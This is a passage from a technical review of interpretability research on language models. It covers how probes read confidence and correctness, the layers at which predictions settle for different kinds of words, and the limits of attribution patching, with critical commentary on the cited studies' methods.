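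This is compatible with the finding that interventions just before the answer leave stated confidence unchanged, since the model may not use everything a probe can read. The experiments also differ in what the model has read by this point, which is every possible answer in a multiple-choice prompt but only the question in the trivia experiment.

Interventions at this position did change whether the model answered. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They built a direction from the difference between high- and low-confidence questions and added it to the hidden states, a method called steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 66.5 per cent with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7 per cent with the strongest towards high confidence. They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from the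 abstention option to the real answers.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The model abstained by outputting "5", and it always output the most probable option, so a shift in probability from "5" to the other options is almost the same thing as abstaining less often. The high- and low-confidence questions were also chosen by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining, so the direction may partly represent a preference for or against "5".

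The unsteered runs give better evidence that models use their confidence. In all four models, including GPT-4o, both calibrated and stated confidence from the runs without a fifth option predicted which questions the model would later decline to answer. Using both measures predicted this better than using either alone, although stated confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at identifying correct answers.

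### Probes that predict whether the answer is right

Probes trained on correctness usually predict whether a model's answer is right better than the model's stated confidence does. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two in five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on questions about facts, logic and mathematics. The models rated their chance of success before answering and again afterwards. The best probes had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than stated confidence before the answer and 0.07 to 0.15 higher after it. Part of this advantage comes from training, since the probes learned from over a thousand labelled examples and the models received no feedback on their ratings.

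Kale also tested how much of the information available after the answer is already present before it. One probe learned to predict correctness from hidden states after the answer. A second probe then learned to reproduce the first probe's estimates from hidden states before the answer, a procedure called distillation. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Questions | Ordinary probe, before the answer | Distilled probe, before the answer | Ordinary probe, after the answer |
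|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Both probes in the middle columns use the same hidden states, so the distilled probe's higher scores must come from information that the ordinary probe did not extract. Estimates between 0 and 1 are easier to learn from than "right" or "wrong" labels, which may be why distillation helps.

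Kale found that calibration was best around layers 16 to 24 and often worse in the last layers, but tested only every eighth layer and averaged by layer number across models of different sizes. Layer 24 has a relative depth of 0.75 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.375 in Qwen3-32B, so the average is weak evidence about relative depth. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives a clearer result for a single 36-layer model that makes forecasts. Probes at layers 19 to 24, a relative depth of 0.53 to 0.67, best predicted which forecasts would prove correct. The AUROC was already about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning.

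Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe on French questions in two models with 8 billion parameters, then tested it on other languages. The probe reads a weighted average of all layers, and its performance fell most when the middle layers were removed. But a probe that gave every layer equal weight performed about as well, so more than one weighting can recover the signal. In Qwen3 8B, reading the last token of the answer instead of the last token of the prompt raised the AUROC in French from 0.73 to 0.82 on one set of questions.

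On the same set, the probe was hardly better in Spanish than the probability of the answer's own tokens, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.81. Stated confidence scored 0.75. In Japanese, which is much less like French, the probe fell to 0.64, while the token probabilities stayed at 0.81. The token probabilities already separate right from wrong answers fairly well, so the main weakness may be in what the model says about its confidence. However, these probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of around 0.6 in both languages.

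### Why stated confidence and accuracy diverge

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the directions that represent accuracy and stated confidence. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, using prompts that asked only for an answer. They trained another to predict stated confidence, using prompts that asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55 per cent of the variance in accuracy and up to 85 per cent in stated confidence, but the cosine similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

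Two probes can have a cosine similarity of zero and still agree on every text. This would happen if the first two numbers in every hidden state were always equal, and one probe read only the first and the other only the second. Miao and Ungar therefore removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, after which accuracy was no longer readable, but probes for stated confidence kept 96 to 99 per cent of their explanatory power. When they removed the directions for stated confidence instead, the accuracy probes kept 72 to 96 per cent. Accuracy and stated confidence are thus mostly, but not completely, separate in the hidden states.

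Cosine similarity also showed some overlap between confidence and accuracy. With the rating prompt, the difference between high- and low-confidence hidden states had a similarity of up to 0.26 with the difference between high- and low-accuracy ones. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity was as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar conclude that reasoning interferes with the representation of confidence. However, their printed example of this prompt asks for the rating first, and they say they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The model hadn't written any reasoning yet, so the cause must be the wording of the prompt or how the model prepares to solve the problem.

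At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the direction for stated confidence moved the model's average rating on maths problems from 18 to 86 per cent between the strongest settings. Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, which reduced the ECE of the ratings from 0.15 to 0.04 in the Llama model and from 0.36 to 0.11 in the Qwen model. This method makes the model write roughly the number the probe supplies, so the improvement shows that the probe is well calibrated, but not that the model could use the same information itself.

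The gap may also be larger because the model rated itself without giving an answer. In Kale's tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.61 when the models gave it before answering and 0.77 when they gave it after. For the open models, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

### Choosing an answer and judging it

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish two accounts of confidence that also apply to language models. In a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. In a second-order account, a partly independent process evaluates the answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested these accounts in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* by showing Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asking whether each was correct. The model accepted 98 per cent of its right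 answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones.

They argue that a purely first-order system could not detect its own errors, because it always chooses the answer with the highest confidence. But the highest probability may be only 0.3, and a system could flag such answers as doubtful without a second evaluation. Their data on which errors the model rejected are more convincing. Among the wrong answers, the probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74 and a probe at the line break after the answer reached 0.96.

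Rejecting an answer and giving it a low rating are similar judgements, so it isn't surprising that one predicts the other. The evaluation is also no more accurate overall than the original signal. Stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the token probabilities. Still, the evaluation seems to draw on some additional information. When the model answered again after checking, its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. Among the wrong answers that the model changed, the line-break probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while the token probabilities and the model's own ratings were no better than chance.

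How separate a model's confidence is from its choice of answer depends on the kind of confidence. Output confidence comes from the same logits as the choice, and the last layers can adjust it only partly independently of the ranking. Stated confidence depends on a further computation that takes the finished answer as input, although it draws on much of the same knowledge. In Gemma 3 27B, this computation takes place in the middle layers at token positions after the answer. Its depth can't be compared directly with the layer at which the answer settled, because the model had already chosen the answer before it processed those positions.

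## Why the layers differ from word to word

Models tend to settle on common words in earlier layers than rare ones, and the same is true of words that are easy to predict from context. These two effects are hard to separate because common words are often predictable. The layers at which a word's meaning becomes readable also vary, but most of the evidence for this compares groups, such as function words and content words, rather than individual words.

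### Function words and content words

Gupta and colleagues used 100,000 prompts for each part of speech and found that determiners first rank top around layer 5, while content words such as nouns and verbs do so around layer 20. The gap appeared in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. At layer 10, the top-ranked token was almost twice as likely to match the final output when that output was a punctuation mark or a function word, such as a determiner or preposition, as when it was a content word.

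They attribute this order to frequency. But an early "the" may just be the tuned lens's default guess. The last crossing gave the same order, but it doesn't rule this out, because a default guess that later layers don't change still counts as an early decision.

A token that isn't as common as "the" can also settle early if the preceding words make it predictable. Gupta and colleagues gave the models factual prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the correct answer is "New York City", and analysed the correct answers. In three-token answers, the first token became Pythia-6.9B's top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" isn't one of the few tokens that dominate the early layers, but hardly anything else is likely after "New York".

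The exact layers are less certain, because the three averages come from different sets of prompts. Pythia-6.9B had 409 prompts for the first token and 924 for the third, while GPT-2 XL had 98 and 631. Some of the drop from layer 27 to layer 12 may be due to differences in the facts each set contained.

Single-token answers reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B, well before the first token of a longer answer did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that starting a long answer is harder because the model has to anticipate the rest of it. Frequency could also explain the gap, since a name usually has its own token only if it is common. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the later tokens of an answer still settled at earlier layers than the first, but the first token of a long answer did not take more layers than a single-token answer.

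*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, found a similar order of word types in Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer model. On 2,500 sentences, the model's prediction settled at layer 21.9 on average for conjunctions, around layer 25 for determiners and prepositions, around layer 27 for nouns and verbs, and at layer 27.9 for proper nouns.

These averages are a poorer measure of timing than they seem. Rathi used the logit lens to track the rank of the actual next word, whether or not the model predicted it. Rathi counted the word as settled at the first layer from which its rank stayed exactly the same for five layers. A word in first place can easily meet this criterion, but the rank of a word in 800th place will almost always change a little at every layer. Rathi assigned words that never met the criterion to the last layer. In this model, five stable layers can start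 no later than layer 24, so an average of 27.9 means that more than 95 per cent of the proper nouns never met it.

The order of word types therefore mostly reflects how often the model predicts each type correctly at any layer. The correct verb never ranked first in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for determiners. Rathi also excluded words that settled before layer 10 from the averages, because the logit lens is unreliable in those layers.

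### Resolution depth

A fairer comparison needs words that end up equally predictable and a measure of timing that doesn't depend on how predictable they are. Riccio and Maturo designed resolution depth for this purpose. They use the tuned lens to read the surprisal of the word that comes next, s_i, after each layer i, starting with the embedding at i = 0. The resolution depth, D, is the average depth at which this surprisal changes, with larger changes counting for more:

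`D = sum of (v_i × |s_i - s_(i-1)|) / sum of |s_i - s_(i-1)|`

Here v_i = (i − 0.5)/L is the midpoint of the step from one layer to the next, as a fraction of the network's L layers. If the surprisal changes by the same amount at every step, D is 0.5 in a network of any size.

In the invented "Paris" example, the probability of "Paris" rose from 0.001 to 0.92 over eight layers. In surprisal, the steps look like this:

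| Step to layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the step | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Surprisal after the step (nats) | 6.91 | 6.91 | 4.61 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Size of the change | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 3.40 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The changes add up to about 7.2 nats. Multiplying each by its midpoint and adding the results gives about 3.3, so D is 3.3/7.2, or 0.46.

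This is lower than the result of any of the four rules for when an output has settled, because surprisal gives so much weight to early steps. The rise from 0.001 to 0.01 at layer 3 counts for 2.3 nats, while the rise from 0.40 to 0.92 over the last two layers counts for 0.8. D describes where in the network the word's probability moved, and the output can still change after that point.

Riccio and Maturo chose an average because a threshold would have put most words in nearly the same place. In their ten models, 60 to 89 per cent of words reached 90 per cent of their total change in the top fifth of the network. D is more evenly spread, with a median between 0.38 and 0.50 depending on the model.

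### Late-resolved words and reading time

People take longer to read words that are hard to predict, and the surprisal a language model assigns to a word predicts its reading time well. Riccio and Maturo asked whether D improves that prediction. They used eight English reading datasets totaling 81,957 words. Six recorded eye movements, and two recorded how long readers spent on each word when the text appeared one word at a time. The models were from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and had up to 6.9 billion parameters.

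Riccio and Maturo used a regression to predict each word's average reading time from the word's length, frequency and final surprisal, the entropy of the prediction, the total change in surprisal across the layers, the surprisal at the most useful intermediate layer, and similar facts about the words before it. They then added D for the word and for the one before it, and tested whether this improved predictions for texts not used to fit the regression.

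Adding D, which measures how late a model resolves a word, improved predictions of reading times by 0.26 millinats per word across all corpora and models combined (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40, p = 0.001). A millinat is a thousandth of a nat, and here it measures how much more probable the observed reading times become. The gain is about 30 per cent of what entropy contributes and 2 per cent of what surprisal contributes. Readers spent longer on late-resolved words, and on the words right after them, than on equally surprising words resolved earlier. The effect was clearest for the GPT-2 models on OneStop, a collection of newspaper articles, where an increase of one standard deviation in D went with 0.6 to 1.3 per cent more time on the word and 1.1 to 1.6 per cent more on the next one.

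The pooled figure gives every word equal weight, so larger corpora count for more. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight corpora as a sample of all the texts they might have used, the average gain was only 0.07 millinats and not significant (p = 0.37). Most of the effect came from OneStop and Natural Stories, a set of ten stories. The gain across the other six corpora was 0.06 (p = 0.16). One of them, a complete Agatha Christie novel, supplied 41 per cent of all the words and showed almost no gain.

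The average is low partly because of the method. Adding two predictors to a regression makes it slightly worse on new texts if the predictors contain no information, and the effect is largest in small corpora. To allow for this, Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers below the last one and recalculated D, which keeps the number of predictors the same but destroys the information about timing. The real D did better than the shuffled one in seven of the eight corpora, by 0.23 millinats on average (p = 0.016). Untrained networks showed no gain. The order of the layers therefore seems to contain information about reading time, but the range Riccio and Maturo predict for a new corpus, −0.14 to 0.60, includes zero.

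The result also depends on the lens. With the logit lens, and with all the layer-based controls calculated the same way, the gain fell to 0.01 (p = 0.39) without the readout from the embedding. Belrose and colleagues now describe the tuned lenses used in the study as severely undertrained, so better lenses could make the effect larger or smaller.

The saturation layer didn't improve the predictions at all, so a link found with one of these measures may not appear with the other.

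### Which words resolve late

Before any matching, words with higher surprisal tended to have a higher D in 79 of the 80 combinations of corpus and model. This agrees with the result for multi-token facts, where less predictable tokens settled later.

Riccio and Maturo then sorted words into ten bands by final surprisal and, within each band, compared the 20 per cent of words with the highest D to the 20 per cent with the lowest. The late-resolved words were shorter in 74 of the 80 combinations, more frequent in 65 and more often function words in 60. Gupta and colleagues found the reverse order. The differences are small, however. Function words made up a median of 55 per cent of late-resolved words and 50 per cent of early-resolved ones.

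The order reverses among equally surprising words, which suggests that function words usually settle early at least partly because they are predictable, not only because of their grammatical role. But the two studies also measure different things. Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which the model's own output first ranked top, which a common word can do by default. Riccio and Maturo followed the word in the text and averaged all the changes in its surprisal. "The" could rank first at layer 5 even if most of the change in its surprisal came at layer 25. Measuring when the output first ranks top among words of equal surprisal would show how much of the reversal comes from matching the words by surprisal.

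In OneStop with GPT-2 XL, the most common late-resolved words of middling surprisal were "and", "in", "a", "the", "to", "for", "more" and "of". The most common early-resolved ones were "the", "have", "has", "is" and "was". Riccio and Maturo suggest that a word resolves late if the words just before it leave several options open and the model needs the wider context to choose between them. This is likely at the start of a new phrase, where many of the late words occur, but "has" or "was" often follows directly from the subject next to it. Since "the" is common in both lists, the depth at which a word resolves must depend on the sentence as well as the word. Accounting for whether a word is a function word in the regression did not change the gain from D either.

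### Function words in their own columns

The layers given so far were measured in the column before a word, where the model predicts that word. Function words also stand out in the early layers of their own columns.

In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) compared the directions and lengths of the hidden states in 100 paragraphs. For each token, they measured the cosine similarity between its hidden state and those of all the tokens in the paragraph, and tested whether this similarity predicted the lengths of those hidden states. They call a token a repelling magnet if hidden states that point in a similar direction to its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long.

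Liu and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the early layers, function words were much more likely than content words to be repelling magnets, with a correlation of up to 0.8. The correlation weakened in deeper layers. In models that process text only from left to right, early tokens can't contain information about later ones, so they gave these models each paragraph twice and analysed the second copy.

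This pattern would appear if function words had short hidden states that point in similar directions, because each one would then be surrounded by other short vectors and count as a repelling magnet. Function words are also the most frequent words in English, so the correlation could be due to grammatical category, frequency or both. It does show that the two groups differ in early layers, but it compares whole paragraphs, so it doesn't identify a layer at which a model represents a given word as a function word.

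Liu and colleagues tested whether the pattern matters, but only in BERT models trained further for specific tasks. When they set the hidden states of the strongest repelling magnets to zero at layer 1, accuracy in labelling parts of speech fell to 7 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when they removed the same number of random tokens. Accuracy in judging sentiment fell less, to 61 per cent, compared with 78 per cent. Setting a hidden state to zero removes everything in it, including the identity of the word, so the experiment can't show whether BERT relies on the magnetic pattern or just on information about which function words are present.

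### Putting split words back together

A word of several tokens has a column for each token, and the last column starts with only the last piece of the word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) measured how many layers a model takes to combine the pieces. They took single-token words in Llama 2 7B and split them artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". At layer 30 of 32, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with the hidden state for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", so the model had largely recovered the word, but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

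The way a word is split can change how the model processes it. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model's next-word predictions were almost the same as for the intact word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter looked for the layers responsible by pairing splits that worked with splits that failed and copying hidden states at the word's last token from one to the other. For two-token words, copying the state after layer 2 (counting from 0) closed 80 per cent of the gap in similarity. Three-token words took about three more layers to reach that level, and each additional token added less than one layer, so six-token words reached it at layer 6.

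Copying the outputs of attention and the feed-forward blocks separately shows what each contributes. "Poor" and "error" share their last piece, so any difference in the last column must come from the earlier piece through attention. Copying only the attention output at layer 1 closed 53 per cent of the gap in such pairs. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output at layer 1 closed 53 per cent. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last one.

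The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested, but the number of layers varied with how the model encodes token order. Models with rotary encodings, which make attention sensitive to the distance between tokens, took 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position took 5 to 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest that attention can find the previous token more directly if it works with distances, but they did not test this.

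A concept probe that reads the last token of each word could succeed a few layers later for words split into many tokens than for words with few, even if the model represents both meanings in the same way. Extra tokens affect the output differently, because the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict and the model settles on them in earlier layers. Comparisons between words have to account for the number of tokens in both the probe results and the output.

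These layer counts are averages over thousands of pairs, and they cover only words that models normally receive in one piece. Models always receive rare names and technical terms in pieces, so there is no intact version to compare with. A model may combine these pieces faster because the same split appeared many times in training, or more slowly because the word appeared less often.

### Concreteness

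Concreteness is a natural property to study from word to word because people have rated tens of thousands of English words on a scale from 1, for abstract words, to 5, for words that refer to something they can perceive. Ghosh and Jiang (2026) used these ratings in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* to study nouns in four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences from Wikipedia, each followed by a question about how concrete a certain noun was in that sentence. At each layer, they trained a small neural network to predict the noun's rating from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

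The predictions correlated strongly with the ratings from the first layers. When the prompt contained only the noun, the correlation reached 0.98 and stayed high throughout the network. When the noun appeared in a sentence, the correlation peaked at 0.82 to 0.92 in the early layers and then declined. People rated the words in isolation, so a hidden state that represents what a noun means in its sentence should match those ratings less well. The decline therefore needn't mean that the models lose the information.

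The 0.98 may be too high. A noun could appear in up to 20 of the sentences, so the network could have memorised individual ratings unless the training and test data had no nouns in common.

Ghosh and Jiang also applied the trained networks to 500 pairs of sentences that use the same concrete noun literally and figuratively, such as a broken window and a window into a company's plans. From about layer 2 onwards, the networks predicted higher concreteness on average for the literal uses. Layer 2 is surprisingly early for a model to have identified a figurative meaning. A simpler explanation is that the figurative sentences contain more abstract words, such as "policy" and "salaries", and attention had already carried traces of these words to the last token. Testing the networks on sentences with the same words in a different order would help to rule this out.

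A different measure placed concreteness in much deeper layers. Ghosh and Jiang calculated the difference of means between concrete and abstract nouns at every layer, then found the one direction that best summarised these differences across the network. In three of the models, this direction began to separate literal from figurative uses well only in the middle layers, and the AUROC stayed around 0.90 from there to the top. They conclude that models compress concreteness into a single direction as depth increases. But hidden states usually grow larger with depth, and they don't mention rescaling the differences before combining them. The shared direction may therefore fit the later layers best because those layers contributed the largest differences.

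The direction has some effect on what the models write. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote 100 figurative sentences, 71 became literal with steering towards concreteness at layer 20, compared with 42 without steering. Steering the other way made only 12 of 100 literal sentences figurative, compared with none without steering.

An onset in the first layers can be consistent with Tikhomirova and Wulff, who placed concreteness later than word frequency. They used the centre of mass, which is near the middle for a curve that starts high and stays high. They also took their readings at each word's own position, while Ghosh and Jiang took theirs at the end of a question that had just named both the noun and the property.

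Neither study shows whether concrete nouns become readable earlier than abstract ones. A correlation at layer 2 describes how well that layer ranks thousands of nouns by concreteness, so it can't show when any single noun becomes readable. To find the layer for "window", researchers would have to track the prediction for that noun through the network and set a threshold for how close it must be to its concreteness rating.

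### Features for a noun the model has not yet read

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) comes closer to a word-by-word measurement. It mainly compares how people and models describe abstract nouns, but it also examines Gemma-3-4B's hidden states with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large set, where each feature ideally has one meaning.

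Chlapanis and colleagues chose 425 nouns in four groups: words for things people perceive or do with their bodies, words for inner states, social words and abstract words. For each noun, another model wrote ten sentences that ended with it and made it easy to guess. They removed the noun and recorded the features active at the last remaining token, where the model being studied predicts the missing word. They took the median over the ten sentences, so a feature counted only if it was active for the same noun in many contexts.

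At layer 17 of 34, about 1,500 features met this condition for at least one noun. The number rose to about 3,500 at layer 24 and then stayed roughly constant. The number of features that responded to at least five nouns from the same group rose slightly after layer 15, stayed level for a long stretch and jumped at the last layer. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that these broader features represent the general theme of the sentence, while the growing number of specific ones reflects the model's choice of the next word.

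The theme may have come from the sentences. The instructions for writing them specified a matching theme, such as visual perception, for the perceptual, emotional and social nouns, but no theme for the abstract nouns. A feature that responds to any sentence about seeing would then count as a feature for visual nouns, even if it had no connection with the missing word. Each layer also has its own autoencoder, so some of the change between layers may come from differences in how well the autoencoders work.

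The published layer counts combine all 425 nouns, so they don't show whether features for concrete nouns appear in earlier layers than features for abstract ones. The underlying recordings could show this, because they contain a separate median for every noun and feature at each layer.

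## Whether concept layers and output layers move together

Concepts often become readable well below the layers where the output settles, but the average gap between these two depths doesn't show whether they are coupled, meaning that they rise and fall together from word to word. The table gives invented measurements for four words in two models with the same concept layers.

| Word | Concept layer | Commitment layer in model 1 | Commitment layer in model 2 |
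|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 18 | 22 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| C | 12 | 22 | 24 |
| D | 14 | 24 | 20 |

In both models, the output settles an average of 10 layers after the concept becomes readable. In model 1 the gap is 10 for every word, and the correlation between the two layers is 1. In model 2 the gaps are 14, 8, 12 and 6, and the correlation is 0. A researcher could use a word's concept layer to predict its commitment layer exactly in model 1, but it would be no help in model 2. The two layers can also move together without a gap between them. If the outputs in model 1 settled at layers 8, 10, 12 and 14, the average gap would be zero and the correlation would still be 1.

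Even when a researcher has measured both layers for many words, the correlation can mislead. Random measurement error makes it too small:

`observed r = true r × sqrt(reliability of concept layer × reliability of commitment layer)`

Reliability is the share of the variation between words that isn't measurement error. Researchers can estimate it by measuring the same words twice, in different sentences. If the concept-layer and output-layer measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, in either order, a perfect correlation between the layers would be measured as about 0.63. The reliability of a concept layer may well be low, because accuracy curves are often so flat that noise determines where they peak. The choice of commitment measure also matters, because a threshold that puts most words in the same few layers, as in Riccio and Maturo's models, leaves little variation to correlate.

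Concept layers and commitment layers can also be correlated without any link between concept and output. Splitting a word into more tokens can make its concept layer later and its commitment layer earlier, which could create a negative correlation in a sample of words with different token counts. If a study uses the same lens to find both layers, hidden states that the lens decodes badly will make both layers appear later and create a positive correlation.

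### Studies that come close

No published study seems to measure both a concept layer and a commitment layer for each word and correlate them. Some studies, such as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, measure only the concept side, and others, such as the one by Gupta and colleagues, measure only the output side.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, measured both concept and output layers in one model, the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They trained probes to recognise five emotions from sound or images, then tested them on text. Accuracy reached 95 per cent of its peak at layer 20. They also ran the logit lens on 90 emotional prompts, 30 for each of three emotions. The word for the emotion first entered the top 50 tokens at a median of layer 23.

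The concept layer (20) comes three layers before the emotion word enters the top 50 (layer 23), but a correlation can't be calculated from these figures because every prompt has the same concept layer. Layer 20 comes from a single accuracy curve, whereas layer 23 summarises 90 separate measurements. The direction of the gap also depends on the measure. If the concept layer is instead defined as the one where probe accuracy peaked, it is layer 27, the last layer (counting from 0), which is four layers after the emotion word enters the top 50. Reaching the top 50 is also a much weaker condition than settling as the output.

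Two other designs record a layer for each item and could be extended. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) used questions with an unstated middle step. It copied the hidden state from each layer into another prompt and checked whether any of three sampled continuations named the middle step. This worked for 41 to 78 per cent of questions, depending on the model and setting, and the middle step first appeared almost exclusively in early layers. Also recording the layer where the model settles on its answer to each question would show whether the two layers are correlated across questions.

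*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) applied the logit lens to single-word translations and recorded the accuracy and language of the output at each of the last ten layers. For each word, this data could show the layer where the right meaning appears and the layer where the output switches to the right language. However, both layers would be identified with the same lens, and the data would miss any meaning that became readable before the last ten layers.

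*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that, in five models and 24 families of concepts, how readable a concept was through the logit lens at its best layer predicted how well steering worked, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. But this correlation is about how readable concepts are, and two concepts can be equally readable at quite different depths.

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) found a delay over the course of training, which is not evidence of a delay between layers. In models of every size tested, probes could read a property almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps, well before the property was readable from the models' outputs.

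The layers where a fact seems to be stored are not necessarily the best ones to edit. Some researchers locate a fact by corrupting the prompt and finding the layers where restoring the original hidden state brings the fact back. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested, for individual facts, whether this restoring effect predicts the success of edits to the model's weights. After accounting for which layer was edited, the size of the effect explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance in how well the edits worked.

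### Stereotypes in the middle, influence at the end

Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, report one of the largest gaps. They used questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about six social categories, such as age and disability. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. According to an additional sentence, the grandson was struggling with the app, so the correct answer is the grandson, while the stereotyped answer is the grandfather.

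To find the concept layer, they added either the correct or the stereotyped answer to the end of each text, averaged the hidden states over all its tokens, and trained a probe to tell the two versions apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did best at layer 15 of 32, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false positives and false negatives) of 0.845. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the best layers were between 21 and 23, with scores of about 0.9. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5.

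The additional sentence in these texts always contradicts the stereotype, so the stereotyped answer is always wrong. The probe may therefore have learned to detect wrong answers, whether or not they are stereotyped. Testing it on texts where the additional sentence supports the stereotype would show whether it detects stereotyped answers or wrong ones.

In all three models, attribution patching gave the last layer's hidden state the largest estimated effect on the model's choice. The gap is therefore the distance from the probe's best layer to the last layer. In Llama, 17 of the 32 layers lie above layer 15, which gives the reported gap of 53 per cent of the depth. The gap was 48 per cent in Gemma and 36 per cent in Qwen.

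### How attribution patching works

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every hidden state a researcher wants to test. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that estimates all the effects from one run on each of two prompts and one backward pass, the calculation that supplies gradients during training. The prompts are a "clean" one, which should lead to the correct answer, and a "corrupted" one, which differs in some key detail. The estimate for one hidden state is:

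`effect ≈ gradient · (h_clean - h_corrupted)`

The gradient is computed on the corrupted run and measures how fast the output score would change if each number in the hidden state changed slightly. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2, and their values in the clean run are higher than in the corrupted run by 2 and 1. Copying the clean state into the corrupted run would then change the output score by an estimated 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.8.

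This estimate would be exact if the score changed at a constant rate from the corrupted state to the clean one, but networks contain many curved functions. Suppose an attention weight follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and copying the clean state moves x from −4 to 4. The weight rises from 0.02 to 0.98, a change of 0.96. But the slope at −4 is only about 0.018, so the estimated change is 8 × 0.018, or about 0.14.

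Tumurchuluun and colleagues used two kinds of prompt pairs. In the first, only the clean prompt contained the additional evidence, and the corrupted prompt omitted it. In the second, both prompts contained evidence, which pointed towards the stereotyped answer in one prompt and away from it in the other. The score was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of its strongest competitor. In Llama, the average size of the estimated effect was 0.394 at the last layer, compared with 0.237 over all layers.

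### Why the effect peaks at the last layer

Exact patching would tend to show the largest effect at the last layer, whatever the prompts were about. If a researcher copies only the hidden state at the last position, where the model gives its answer, copying it after the last layer reproduces the entire difference between the two prompts, as in Rana's experiment. In lower layers, that state contains only what attention has brought to the position so far, so the effect usually grows towards the last layer unless later layers amplify the copied state.

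Copying the hidden states at all positions gives a flat curve instead. Every layer above the copied one then computes exactly what it did in the clean run, so the effect is the entire difference between the runs, whichever layer is copied. In a purely linear network, the attribution estimate would be exact and therefore also flat. If the estimate rises towards the last layer under this procedure, the rise must come from approximation errors.

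Tumurchuluun and colleagues don't specify which positions they used, but a peak at the last layer would not be informative about stereotypes under either choice. Nanda makes a similar point about a task in which GPT-2 Small must identify who received a bag. The relevant information is obviously at the changed name before the first layer and at the final position after the last one. The informative result was that it moved sharply from one to the other during layers 7 and 8.

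The linear approximation used in attribution patching adds further uncertainty. Nanda found that it works well for small parts of a model, such as single attention heads, but badly for the residual stream, which Tumurchuluun and colleagues patched. Linear estimates are most accurate for small changes, and replacing a whole hidden state is a large change. Layer normalisation was one suspected cause, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that attribution patching on the residual stream was hardly more accurate in versions of GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation.

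Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change. They propose a reliability score that compares the estimate with the largest term it leaves out:

`score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimated effect|)`

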